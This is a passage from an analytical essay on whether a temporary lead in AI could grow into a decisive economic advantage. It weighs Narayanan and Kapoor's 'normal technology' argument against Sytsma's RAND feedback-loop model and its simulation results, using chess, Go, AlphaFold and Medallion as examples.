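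Chess computers support Barak and Edelman's point about humans with tools, because Western players lost their advantage once Soviet players had the machines too. The evidence from Go is less clear, because younger professionals kept their advantage over older ones. Barak and Edelman class choosing shares for next week's return as a short-term task, so Medallion is not a counterexample to diminishing returns over long periods. None of the narrow systems was used for long-term strategy, so it remains untested whether an AI system could become far better at it than humans with AI advisers.

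Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that the main limits on an AI system come from the world around it. The law journal Jotwell illustrates their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion with a legal example, in which building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates early adoption from the slower adaptation that follows, when organisations and laws have to change.

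Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though keeping it is very costly. They conclude that an AI system could not overcome such external limits by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor treated chess as an exception, because a computer's speed gives it an enormous advantage over humans. They doubted that AI could gain a similar advantage in forecasting elections and other political events, where they thought trained people with simple software could already get close to the best possible result. The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that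 human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that better AI tools will also improve human forecasts.

Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. A slow start could still be followed by a break from the historical pattern.

Protein prediction fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. AlphaFold 2 was a huge technical advance, but a better predicted structure doesn't speed up clinical trials. In other cases the later stages take little time, as when Go professionals learned better openings from programs or when Medallion trades on a prediction. So the limits outside the AI system vary greatly by task. A more general system might also ease those limits, for example by designing better trials, which AlphaFold could not do.

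If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, copying was seldom the main obstacle to a decisive edge, because the owner would have had to wait for the rest of society to adapt even if no one had copied its system. But slow diffusion can also make copying more important, because it gives rivals more time to catch up before the owner turns its lead into profit.

### When a lead reinforces itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, the economist Tobias Sytsma asks when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence would grow instead of fading. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which AI ability, investment and the use of AI in the economy reinforce one another, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

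His model follows the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc. In its simplest version, with plenty of computer hardware and fast investment, x is the gap in technology and z is the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI:

yearly change in x = a·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + b·z

The numbers a and b show what each gap does by itself. They are negative if the follower naturally catches up. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, for example by providing data, and ρ measures how much better technology leads to wider use. If a and b are both negative, the lead fades only when

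a × b > β × ρ

Suppose a and b are both −0.14, so that each gap would halve in about five years by itself and their product is 0.0196. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.0196, so the lead fades, but it takes about 17 years to halve if the two gaps start equal. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is above 0.0196, and the lead grows by about 6% a year. The lead can therefore become permanent even though knowledge keeps spreading to the follower.

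A lead can also grow if a is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up further AI research, or if the leader spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can. In the second case, a shortage of hardware protects the leader even if everyone knows how to build the software.

A Go program has almost none of these feedback loops. Its training games come from self-play, so more users don't make it stronger, and playing better Go brings in little money for hardware. With β and ρ close to zero, the model implies that the lead fades as rivals learn. This matches what happened, but it is a weak test of the model, because Sytsma designed it for AI that can do any human's work.

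Stockfish also has a modest feedback loop, because its success probably attracts more volunteers, whose computers help improve it. The loop is confined to chess, so a lasting lead in one task is very different from the growing income gap in Sytsma's model.

Isomorphic could develop a more important feedback loop by using money from drugs to pay for computing, data and trials, which might then lead to more drugs. Until its drugs bring in enough to pay for further improvements, investors are covering the cost.

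Sytsma ran the model with randomly chosen values for its uncertain quantities and with initial leads of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The leader and follower started with equal incomes, and he counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

| Initial lead | Investment adjusts | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs with a 100-fold income gap |
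| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs whether it began at three months or at two years. In the model, the feedback loops determine whether a lead grows, and the lead's initial length mainly affects how large the gap becomes within 20 years. If this is right, then to judge the danger from a lead we need to know whether using the system helps its owner build the next one, as well as how many months a rival needs to catch up with one version.

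The percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew a, which is positive when better AI speeds up AI research, evenly from the range between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive value. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive value, only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap. The frequent dominance in the simulations thus comes mostly from the assumption that AI research speeds itself up.

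The model also leaves out alliances and other countries. It tracks income, not military power, as Sytsma notes in a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He also points out there that historical leads such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors eroded. The game programs' leads faded too, but they had no strong feedback loop that could have kept them growing, so we can't infer from them how quickly rivals would have to copy a system that helps its owner build a better one.
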